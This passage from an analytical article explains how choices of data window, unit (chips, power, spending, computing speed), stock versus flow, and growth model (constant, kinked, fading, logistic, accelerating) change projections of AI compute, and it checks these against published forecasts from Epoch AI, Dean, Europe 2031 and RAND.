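| Q1 2023 | 92,000 | 2.5 years | 3.67x | 670x | 3.23x | 352x |
| Q1 2024 | 571,000 | 1.5 years | 2.58x | 115x | 2.73x | 152x |

At the endpoint rates, Nvidia would sell 273 million H100e in the third quarter of 2030 using the 2024 start, 521 million using the 2022 start and 1.59 billion using the 2023 start. The highest figure is almost six times the lowest, though all three use the same data and formula.

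Moving the start from 2022 to 2023 drops three quarters of slow growth and raises the endpoint rate. Moving it again, to 2024, drops the four fastest quarters and lowers the endpoint rate. The regression rate barely changes with the first move, because the slow quarters are at the edge of the window and have little weight, but it does change with the second. Regression therefore protects against an unlucky starting quarter, but it doesn't correct for including a year that no longer resembles the present.

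A longer window does not necessarily give a better estimate, but starting before 2022 would not have been an obvious mistake here. An earlier Epoch AI calculation of the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019 gave growth of 2.3x a year, which happens to be closer to the current rate than the estimate that starts in 2022. The two are not strictly comparable, because the earlier calculation measures the installed total and the later one measures quarterly sales.

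The usual argument for a long window is precision. With n equally spaced points, Σ(t − t̄)² equals n(n² − 1)/12, so halving the number of points makes the standard error of the slope almost three times as large if the scatter stays the same. But Nvidia's points have been much closer to a straight line since early 2024, and the regression on those seven quarters has almost exactly the same standard error as the regression on all 14. The 90 percent interval is 2.4x to 3.1x for the seven quarters and 3.0x to 3.7x for all 14. A forecaster who dropped the earlier half of the data would have ended up much closer to the rate that Epoch AI later adopted.

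A window can also be too short. If it is shorter than one product generation, it may cover only the burst of sales that follows a launch or only the pause after it. Nvidia's sales of computing power rose 49 percent in the last quarter of 2024 and 37 percent in the quarter after that, as Blackwell chips came to market. In the following two quarters they rose 12 and 25 percent. The first two quarters give an annualised growth factor of 4.2x, and the next two give 1.95x.

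### Fitting a break

Instead of discarding the earlier data, a forecaster can let the growth rate change at a chosen date. The result is a *kinked exponential*, which on a logarithmic chart is two straight lines that meet:

ln C_t = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the break. Before τ, the last term is zero and the growth factor is e^b. After τ, the slope is b + d and the growth factor is e^(b + d). An ordinary regression is the special case where d is zero, so comparing d with its standard error tests whether growth changed.

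A fit to the Nvidia data from the first quarter of 2023 onward, with a break in the growth rate in the first quarter of 2024, gives growth of 5.2x a year before the break and 2.5x after it. A forecast would use only the second rate, which multiplies sales by 93 in five years. A single straight line through the same 11 quarters gives 3.23x a year, which multiplies sales by 352 over the same period.

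The later rate is lower than the 2.73x from a separate regression on the same later quarters because a kinked fit forces the two lines to meet. Separate regressions allow a gap between the lines, which makes sense if sales jumped at the break, for example because a new company entered the data. If only the growth rate changed, requiring the lines to meet is more realistic, and the earlier data help determine where the second line starts.

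The analyst also has to choose the break date τ. A problem set from the University of Siegen divides a series of GDP per person into three periods by eye. It leaves the erratic years from 1959 to 1973 without a model, then fits one constant growth rate to 1973–2005 and another to the faster years that follow. The standard econometric method is to try every possible break date and keep the one with the smallest squared errors. Even random data will bend somewhere, so after such a search the ordinary test for d is too lenient and makes a break look more convincing than it is.

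Moving the break shows how much each estimated growth rate depends on its date. With the break one quarter earlier, Nvidia's growth rate before the break rises from 5.2x to 7.0x, but the rate after it rises only from 2.47x to 2.54x. The rate during the surge is therefore poorly determined, but a forecast needs the later rate, which hardly depends on the exact date.

It is unclear whether growth has slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it has, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. The data are compatible with steady growth, but with fewer than three years of quarterly figures and one complete change of generation, they would also be compatible with a moderate slowdown. If Rubin sales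 bring another burst of growth, the rate estimated since 2024 could rise without any change in the underlying trend.

### "AI and Compute" and its successors

The best-known growth rate in this field has also been revised. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000x. This rate describes the computation used to train one model, which can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if developers use more chips per run or train for longer.

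The analysis ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the detailed account of the data, explains that the sample consisted of relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Where possible, the researchers counted the operations in a model and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. They aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two to three. Over five years, a threefold error in one endpoint would change the estimated annual growth factor by about a quarter, so measurement error alone could not make slow growth look like 11.5x a year.

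OpenAI later added older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, and reported that compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. This is in effect a kinked exponential. A single rate calculated from the endpoints of the whole 58 years would give a doubling time of around 16 months, which doesn't fit either period.

The 2018 text warned that past trends could not show how long growth would last, but argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this pace would soon become unaffordable.

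Estimates based on more data gave slower growth, mainly because the data covered a longer period. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]* gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, or 3.8x a year, for 2012 to mid-2021. In a larger dataset, models from the years covered by OpenAI's 2018 estimate have a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's original figure, so the 2018 estimate was a fair description of its period.

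In the same dataset, models from December 2017 to February 2022 have a doubling time of 4.5 months, but all the models from 2012 to 2022 together have a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than that of either period fitted separately. This can happen because the two fitted lines don't meet. The second line starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the first ends, so a single line through all the data is flatter than either.

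One explanation for the apparent slowdown is that the data mix two trends. Around 2016, a few companies began to spend far more on individual models than anyone else, and AlphaGo Zero remained the largest known training run for almost four years. The fitted line looks steep when runs like that fall at the end of the sample and much flatter when they fall in the middle. On this view, growth among ordinary models hardly changed, and the apparent slowdown came from which models the researchers counted. Alternatively, a single trend may have slowed after 2017. A forecast based on the first explanation requires separate growth rates for ordinary and very large models, while one based on the second requires a single, lower rate for all models.

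Epoch AI's later estimates vary less, but they still depend on the models and years included. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4x a year for AI models since 2010, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1x for the most notable models over a similar period. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI currently estimates roughly 5x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4x to 6x. This rate, a doubling every 5.2 months, is faster than the two estimates that start in 2010 but less than half the rate estimated in 2018. Over five years, growth of 5x a year multiplies training compute by 3,125, and the ends of the interval give 1,024 and 7,776. A 3.4-month doubling time would multiply it by about 205,000.

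## Chips, power, money and computing speed grow at different rates

Forecasters can measure AI hardware by the number of chips, the electricity the chips need, the money companies spend on them or the speed at which they compute. All four grow quickly, but at different rates, because newer chips each do more computing, and do more per watt and per dollar. Forecasters therefore need to adjust a growth rate for one of these measures before applying it to another.

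### Growth factors multiply

Computing speed splits into two factors in several ways:

computing speed = number of chips × speed per chip

computing speed = power × speed per watt

computing speed bought in a period = spending × speed per dollar

If one quantity is the product of two others, its growth factor is the product of theirs. For example, according to Epoch AI, the combined computing speed of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of chips rose only about 65 percent. The average chip must therefore have become about 2/1.65 = 1.21 times as fast.

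The log growth rates of the two factors add. Percentages don't, because

(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab

The last term hardly matters for ordinary economic growth, where 2 percent and 3 percent combine to 5.06 percent, but it matters a great deal for compute. Suppose the power that AI chips draw grows 70 percent a year and their efficiency, the computing speed per watt, improves 35 percent a year. Computing speed then grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.35 = 2.295, or about 130 percent a year. Adding the percentages gives only 105 percent. The log growth rates, 0.531 and 0.300, add to 0.831, which converts back to a factor of 2.295.

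When two growing quantities are multiplied, the reciprocals of their doubling times add, so 1/D = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂. Computing speed is power multiplied by speed per watt, so the doubling time of speed per watt can be found from the other two. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing speed at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. Since 1/7 − 1/10 is 3/70, speed per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months, or improves by 43 percent a year. This is close to the roughly 40 percent a year that Epoch AI gives for AI hardware in general, though the check is only rough because the fastest site may not be the one with the most power.

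### The leading AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, gives the most detailed breakdown. They collected public data on about 500 systems and fitted growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between the start of 2019 and early 2025. The table gives those rates, the values for the leading system in March 2025 (xAI's Colossus), and the paper's projection for the leading system in June 2030.

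| Quantity | Growth factor | Log growth rate | March 2025 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (16-bit operations per second) | 2.5x | 0.916 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 0.470 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x | 0.470 | – | – |
| Power | 2.0x | 0.693 | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Speed per watt | 1.34x | 0.293 | – | – |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 0.642 | $7 billion | $200 billion |

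Over the same five years and three months, the leading system would have 10 times as many chips, cost almost 30 times as much, need 30 times the power and compute 100 times as fast.

The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year, which multiplies to 2.56x and matches the measured 2.5x within rounding. The power figures fit less well, since 2.0x growth in power and 1.34x growth in energy efficiency multiply to 2.68x. Elsewhere the study says power doubles every 13 months, or 1.90x a year, which would bring the product down to 2.54x. Its projection of 9 GW also implies about 1.9x. Over five years, power would grow 32-fold at 2.0x a year and 25-fold at 1.9x.

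These rates describe the leading systems in a dataset that covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Speed per chip rose 1.6x a year in those systems but only 1.38x for AI chips in general at 16-bit precision, probably because the builders of the largest systems buy the best chips. The speed of the fastest system grew more slowly than that of the top ten. Colossus was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leading system in January 2019, which is growth of about 1.9x a year. That rate is measured from a high starting point, because Summit was well above the trend for its date.

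### Spending and chip generations

Dividing the study's 2.5x annual growth in speed by its 1.9x annual growth in cost shows speed per dollar improving by about 32 percent a year. A newer estimate from Epoch AI, for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent. That estimate is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment it is 45 percent, which is the rate to use with a spending forecast that doesn't remove inflation.

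The 49 percent is an average of two very different periods. Performance per dollar improved only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, which makes it possible to split each year's growth:

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing performance bought |
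|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.10x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | 1.63x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

In logarithms, spending accounted for 85 percent of the growth in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. The totals changed far less than their causes did. (They differ somewhat from growth in H100e, because this calculation weights each chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic and covers a slightly different list of chips.)

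A forecast based on spending therefore depends on where the industry is between chip generations. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies was growing at a fairly steady 70 percent a year. Combined with chips that had historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, this suggested that computing capacity was growing 2x to 3x a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.2x, and using the newer 49 percent figure instead of 30 percent gives 2.5x.

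Spending has since accelerated. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. At that pace, the computing capacity bought would grow 3.2x a year if performance per dollar improved 49 percent and 2.3x if it improved 6 percent. Both figures are only approximations, because capital spending also pays for buildings and electrical equipment.

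### Seventy percent in four units

Readers may reasonably take "70 percent a year" in a forecast of AI infrastructure as the growth of computing speed. The next table shows how fast computing speed would grow if the 70 percent measured something else.

| What grows 70 percent a year | Annual improvement in speed per unit | Growth in computing speed | Five-year multiple of computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
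| Computing speed | – | 70% | 14x |
| Power | 35% per watt | 130% | 64x |
| Spending | 49% per dollar | 153% | 104x |
| Number of chips | 60% per chip | 172% | 149x |

The last row uses the 60 percent rate for the leading supercomputers. With the 38 percent rate for AI chips in general, the multiple would be 71x. The improvement rates may not last five years either, but any plausible values leave a large gap between the first row and the others.

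Applying the growth rate of computing speed to power overstates demand when efficiency is improving. If computing speed grows 70 percent a year and efficiency improves 35 percent, power grows by a factor of 1.70/1.35, or 26 percent a year, and reaches 3.2 times its starting level in five years. A utility that applied the 70 percent directly to power would plan for 14.2 times the starting level, about four and a half times what is needed.

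OpenAI's data centre power grew 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing speed grew an estimated 17-fold. The company disclosed power of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this corresponds to the computing speed of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips. It calculated these speeds from the power figures, using chip specifications and an assumed mix of chips, so the comparison illustrates the calculation but does not independently test it.

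### Stock and flow

The growth rate also depends on whether a forecaster measures the stock of capacity or the flow of additions. Let S be the stock at the end of a year, and suppose that additions grow by a factor g each year and that no chips leave service. If this has gone on for a long time, each year's additions are 1/g of the next year's, so the stock is

S = A(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g/(g − 1)

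where A is the latest year's additions. The stock is then a fixed multiple of the additions and grows at the same factor, g. At 2.5x a year, 60 percent of all capacity is less than a year old. At 1.7x, the share is 41 percent.

When the growth of additions changes, the stock's growth takes time to catch up. If the stock grew by a factor G in one year and additions then grow by g, the stock's next growth factor is

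1 + g(1 − 1/G)

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while additions grew 2.7x, which illustrates this lag. The formula implies that the stock had grown about 3.9x in 2024, so its growth rate was falling towards that of additions but was still higher in 2025.

The table below starts from a stock that tripled in 2025 and follows it under three assumptions about additions.

| Growth of additions from 2026 | Stock growth, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Five-year multiple of the stock |
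|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 2.67x | 2.56x | 2.52x | 2.50x | 108x |
| 1.7x a year | 2.13x | 1.90x | 1.81x | 1.73x | 22x |
| None | 1.67x | 1.40x | 1.29x | 1.18x | 4.3x |

In the last row, chipmakers sell the same amount of computing speed every year as they did in 2025, yet the stock grows 67 percent in 2026. A year of roughly 70 percent growth in the stock can therefore occur without any growth in sales. In the middle row, a forecaster who applied the additions' 70 percent growth rate to the stock would project a 14-fold increase instead of the correct 22-fold.

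Labels don't always make clear which quantity a growth rate describes. Epoch AI estimated its earlier rate of 3.3x a year from quarterly sales, but one of its data pages describes it as growth in total available computing capacity. Sales and total capacity would grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth, which the AI chip market has not had.

### Retired chips and chips not yet running

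Epoch AI includes retired chips in its count of the stock, reasoning that AI chips generally last several years and that recent sales make up most of the total. The chips' lifespan is disputed.

The effect of retiring old chips depends on how fast sales grow. If chips leave service after L years and sales are multiplied by g each year, retired chips make up g^(−L) of everything ever sold. With a four-year life, that is 2.6 percent of the total at 2.5x a year, 12 percent at 1.7x and 41 percent at 1.25x. Ignoring retirement makes little difference while sales more than double each year, but it causes a serious error in a long forecast in which growth slows.

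As long as the growth factor and the chips' lifetime stay constant, retirement makes the stock smaller without changing its growth rate. If the lifetime became shorter, the stock would grow more slowly during the transition. Owners with a limited power supply have a reason to retire chips sooner, since replacing old chips with efficient new ones gives them more computing speed from the same supply.

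Companies also need time to put new chips into operation. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The January figure of more than 15 million was lower because it lacked most of the last quarter's Nvidia sales. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of the year. But the delay from sale to operation can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer.

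A constant delay between selling chips and running them doesn't affect the growth rate either, because it only moves the curve to a later date, but a changing delay does. If the amount sold tripled in a year while the delay lengthened from one quarter to two, the amount running would grow by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3. A shortage of power or finished buildings could lengthen the delay this way without any change in chip sales.

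### What counts as AI capacity

Differences in definition can be larger than any of these effects. DCNN Magazine reports a forecast by Structure Research, a consulting firm, that AI-focused data centre capacity will rise from roughly 2.3 GW "today" to 150 GW by 2030, a 66-fold increase. Epoch AI puts the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, which would make 150 GW a fivefold increase. Over four years, reaching 150 GW would require growth of 184 percent a year from 2.3 GW, or 50 percent a year from 30 GW.

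Structure Research's 2.3 GW must cover a much narrower category. OpenAI used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, for a total of 3.3 GW. The magazine's summary doesn't define "AI-focused". Unless the 150 GW figure is based on the same narrow definition, part of the 66-fold increase comes from reclassifying existing capacity.

Counts in gigawatts also differ in how much of the data centre they include. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips in Epoch AI's database need over 10 GW. Servers, networking and cooling add to this, and Epoch AI estimates that chips account for about 40 percent of the power an AI data centre uses. Dividing 10 GW by 0.4 gives 25 GW, so "over 10 GW" and "about 30 GW" are consistent. A forecaster who started with the figure for chips and ended with one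 for whole data centres would overstate total growth by a factor of about 2.5, which over five years raises the annual growth factor by 20 percent.

Comparisons between countries also depend on the unit. The Europe 2031 scenario's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which builds on Dean's forecast of the same name, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e. The two figures imply that hardware in China delivers about 40 percent as much computing speed per watt as hardware elsewhere. The forecast uses gigawatts because it mainly covers electricity planning and how Europe compares with the United States, which uses the same chips. H100e would be the better unit for comparing China's ability to train AI models with America's.

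According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is located in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent is in the United States. The 5 percent share is instead based on who owns the chips, and companies can own or rent hardware abroad.

H100e measures only one kind of performance. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI measures the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent repeatedly rereads a large amount of stored text and adds a little to it, so the work depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. Li's index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, each request in the test workload has 262,000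 tokens (short pieces of text) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process.

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x (90 percent interval: 4.2x to 5.1x), while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6x. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. In mid-2026 they supplied half of the computing speed but 73 percent of the capacity to run agents. On Li's index, an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200, the last major chip of the previous generation.

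The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change, but if newer chips fell short by more, it would be lower.

Epoch AI expects growth on this measure to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth of the stock. If yearly additions kept growing 3.3x, the stock would grow about 3.6x in the following year, according to the stock-and-flow formula. The next chip generation is also likely to help less. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's coming VR200 has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, compared with the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

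## How the growth assumption changes projected compute

A projection of compute capacity requires a starting value, a growth rate and an assumption about how that rate will change. The examples below all start from 20 million H100e, roughly what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI, so they differ only in the growth rate and how it changes.

### Constant rates from one starting point

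The table's first row assumes growth of 70 percent a year. Dean projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25x a year up to the end of 2027. The other two rates are Epoch AI estimates. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, and Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total available computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. The table applies all four rates to the stock.

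| Growth factor | Five-year multiple | H100e at end of 2030 | Ten-year multiple | H100e at end of 2035 | Time to 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 14.2x | 284 million | 202x | 4.0 billion | 4.3 years |
| 2.25x | 57.7x | 1.15 billion | 3,325x | 67 billion | 2.8 years |
| 2.5x | 97.7x | 1.95 billion | 9,537x | 191 billion | 2.5 years |
| 3.3x | 391x | 7.8 billion | 153,000x | 3.1 trillion | 1.9 years |

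Two constant-rate forecasts with annual growth factors a and b differ by a factor of (a/b)^T after T years. After one year, growth of 2.5x a year gives 1.47 times as much capacity as growth of 1.7x a year. The ratio rises to 6.9 after five years and 47 after ten.

An error in the starting value affects the projection less than an error in the growth rate, because the percentage error stays constant over time. The lower of Epoch AI's two estimates is that 12 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Starting from 12 million instead of 20 million would make every later figure 40 percent lower. This is equivalent to a delay of ln(20/12)/k years, which is under seven months at 2.5x a year and just under a year at 1.7x.

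The ten-year projections seem implausible at the higher growth rates. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If computing speed grew 2.5x a year and efficiency improved 35 percent a year, the data centres would need about 14,000 GW by the end of 2035, about 11 times the 1,280 GW that Dean gives for all US power capacity in 2025. If computing speed grew 1.7x a year with the same efficiency gains, they would need about 300 GW.

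### Growth that fades

A model of slowing growth needs a rate that depends on time. Let g(t) be the log growth rate at time t, which is the slope of ln C at that moment. A simple assumption is that it shrinks by the same proportion every year:

g(t) = g₀e^(−λt)

Here g₀ is the log growth rate at the start, and λ (lambda) sets how quickly it falls. The change in ln C over T years is the area under g(t):

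ln C(T) − ln C₀ = ∫₀ᵀ g₀e^(−λt) dt = g₀(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

Raising e to the power of each side gives

C(T) = C₀ exp(g₀(1 − e^(−λT))/λ)

where exp(x) means e^x. Statisticians call this a Gompertz curve.

Suppose growth starts at 2.5x a year (g₀ = ln 2.5 = 0.916) and λ = 0.25. The log growth rate then falls 22 percent a year, halving every 2.8 years. After five years the exponent is 0.916 × 0.7135/0.25 = 2.615, so capacity has multiplied by 13.7, a CAGR of 69 percent. The next table shows the same path over other horizons and compares it with constant growth of 70 percent a year.

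| Horizon | Multiple, fading growth | CAGR over the horizon | Annual growth rate at the end | Multiple at a constant 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25x | 125% | 104% | 1.70x |
| 3 years | 6.92x | 91% | 54% | 4.91x |
| 5 years | 13.7x | 69% | 30% | 14.2x |
| 7 years | 20.7x | 54% | 17% | 41.0x |
| 10 years | 28.9x | 40% | 8% | 202x |

The two forecasts are within 4 percent of each other at five years, but at ten years the constant-rate forecast is seven times as high. The CAGR of this path depends on the period measured, and from this start date it is 69 percent only over five years. A forecaster who quotes that figure should therefore give both the start and end dates.

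The multiple also has an upper limit. As T grows, e^(−λT) approaches zero and the multiple approaches e^(g₀/λ), which equals 1/λ years of growth at the starting rate. With λ = 0.25 and a starting rate of 2.5x per year, that is four years of growth, so the multiple never exceeds 2.5⁴, or about 39.

That makes long forecasts very sensitive to λ, which nobody can measure well from a few years of data. With λ = 0.1, capacity multiplies by 37 in five years and 328 in ten. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies by 5.4 in five years and by only 6.2 in ten.

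Growth that fades to nothing may also be too pessimistic. As Epoch AI points out, even flat spending on compute would enlarge the stock for years, and chips would go on improving. A forecaster can add a floor, g_f, below which the log growth rate does not fall:

C(T) = C₀ exp(g_f T + (g₀ − g_f)(1 − e^(−λT))/λ)

With the same start and λ but a floor of 1.25x a year, capacity grows 22-fold in five years and 119-fold in ten. The floor has little effect at first but later accounts for most of the growth.

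### Logistic growth

In the fading model the growth rate falls with time. In a logistic model it falls as capacity approaches a limit, K, which might stand for the most hardware that the available power or money could support:

dC/dt = kC(1 − C/K)

While C is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When C reaches half of K, the log growth rate is half of k, and it goes to zero as C approaches K. The solution is the familiar S-shaped curve:

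C(t) = K/(1 + (K/C₀ − 1)e^(−kt))

Projected compute depends on how growth slows, even when the initial growth rate and the ceiling are the same. A logistic path and the fading path above both start at 2.5x a year and level off at 39 times the starting capacity. The logistic path reaches 5.7x after two years, compared with 4.2x on the fading path, and 29x after five years, compared with 13.7x, because logistic growth stays fast for longer and then slows abruptly.

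Early data give very little information about where the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling tenfold, from 39x to 390x, would move the logistic path only from 2.46x to 2.50x after one year, and from 5.7x to 6.2x after two. Estimates of chip sales can be off by up to 1.5x in either direction, so they could not distinguish the two paths at that stage. After five years, however, the path with the lower ceiling is at 29x and the other is at 79x. The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a count of the machines that make chips.

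### Accelerating growth

Growth can also speed up. In the simplest model, the log growth rate rises by a fixed amount, a, each year, so ln C(T) = ln C₀ + k₀T + aT²/2. If growth starts at 1.7x a year and a = 0.1, capacity multiplies by 50 in five years, a CAGR of 118 percent, and by about 29,900 in ten years.

A second version ties the rate to capacity itself, on the theory that more compute helps people to make still more:

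dC/dt = k₀C(C/C₀)^ε

The solution is C(t) = C₀(1 − εk₀t)^(−1/ε). With ε = 0.1, each tenfold increase in capacity raises the log growth rate by 26 percent. If growth starts at 1.7x a year, capacity multiplies by 21.8 in five years and by 1,927 in ten, and the formula goes to infinity after 18.8 years. Real capacity can't become infinite, so the model is usable only well before that date.

Compute growth might accelerate somewhat. Dean expects AI companies to automate part of their chip design in 2027, but he assumes this has only a small effect, raising the average chip's efficiency to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2 times. Epoch AI describes a larger possible acceleration. If the leading AI developers came to use most of the world's compute and still wanted 4x growth a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to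 speed up the economy dramatically.

| Path | After 5 years | Five-year CAGR | After 10 years | Ten-year CAGR | Time to 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1.7x | 14.2x | 70% | 202x | 70% | 4.3 years |
| Fading from 2.5x, no floor | 13.7x | 69% | 28.9x | 40% | 4.0 years |
| Fading from 2.5x to 1.25x | 22.1x | 86% | 119x | 61% | 3.3 years |
| Logistic from 2.5x, ceiling 39x | 29.0x | 96% | 38.9x | 44% | 2.7 years |
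| Accelerating from 1.7x, a = 0.1 | 49.6x | 118% | 29,900x | 180% | 3.3 years |
| Accelerating from 1.7x, ε = 0.1 | 21.8x | 85% | 1,927x | 113% | 3.9 years |

The third and last rows show nearly the same compute after five years, with CAGRs of 86 and 85 percent. Because growth is slowing in one and speeding up in the other, they differ by a factor of 16 after ten years.

### How published forecasts get their rates

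Dean's growth rate combines growth in chip production with improvement in chip efficiency. He expected two stages to limit production: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory. For each, he assumed that raw capacity would double every year but that harder manufacturing would reduce that growth by a factor of 1.2, to about 1.65x. For efficiency, he used the historical trend of 1.35x a year, which he checked against Nvidia's expected products. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.23x, which he rounded to 2.25x.

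Dean did not expect this growth to last. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production lines, so production could expand a lot within existing factories. He expected that spare capacity to run out after 2027 and growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25x a year. With efficiency still improving 1.35x a year, the total computing speed of the chips made each year would grow 1.69x annually. Dean projected a stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, including 60 million made that year. At the slower rate, the stock would reach about 660 million at the end of 2030. If it instead kept growing 2.25x a year, it would reach 1.14 billion.

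Europe 2031 includes the slowdown in its projection. Annual growth falls from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of limits on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. That is a CAGR of 65 percent over five years if "by 2031" means the start of that year, or 52 percent over six years if it means the end.

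The stated growth rates don't show which reading is right. A fade from 2.2x to 1.25x over five years implies a λ of 0.25 (the value in the example above) and a multiple of 9.4. Over six years, it implies a λ of 0.21 and a multiple of 14.7. The forecast's multiple of about 12 lies between these two multiples.

Extending either CAGR would be misleading. Five more years of growth at 65 percent a year would take 370 GW to about 4,600 GW, compared with about 1,130 GW at 1.25x a year, the rate the forecasters expect by then.

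The team also checked its forecast against the supply of EUV machines. It assumed about 700 machines by 2031, in theory enough to produce 780 to 870 GW of AI hardware from 2026 onwards. Half of that is 390 to 430 GW, a little above the projected total, so the forecast is physically possible if AI chips get nearly half of the machines' output.

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter summary of its report on AI's power requirements, projects demand of 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030, which implies growth of 69 percent a year. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), gives the same RAND projections and puts 2025 demand at about 21 GW. From that base, demand grows 80 percent a year until 2027 and 73 percent a year over the whole period to 2030. So a forecast based on "exponential" growth in chip supply can still have a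 falling growth rate in power.

| Forecast | What it measures | Start | End | Method | Implied CAGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | World AI compute, H100e | 10 million, March 2025 | 100 million, end of 2027 | Chip production × chip efficiency | 125% |
| Dean | World AI power, GW | 15, 2025 | 62, 2027 | H100e × power per H100e | 103% |
| Europe 2031 | World AI power, GW | 30, start of 2026 | 370, 2031 | Fading growth, checked against EUV machines | 65% or 52% |
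| RAND | World AI power, GW | 68, 2027 | 327, 2030 | Extrapolated chip supply | 69% |
| Satariano and colleagues | World AI chips | 20 million, mid-2026 | 200 million, end of 2028 | Constant nine-month doubling | 151% |
| JLL | All data centres, GW | 103, about 2025 | 200, 2030 | Property-market research | 14% |

Most of the rates in the table are for power rather than computing speed, so some are closer than they look. If efficiency improves 35 percent a year, RAND's 69 percent growth in power corresponds to 2.28x a year in computing speed, almost the same as Dean's 2.25x. The two readings of the Europe 2031 forecast correspond to 2.23x and 2.05x.

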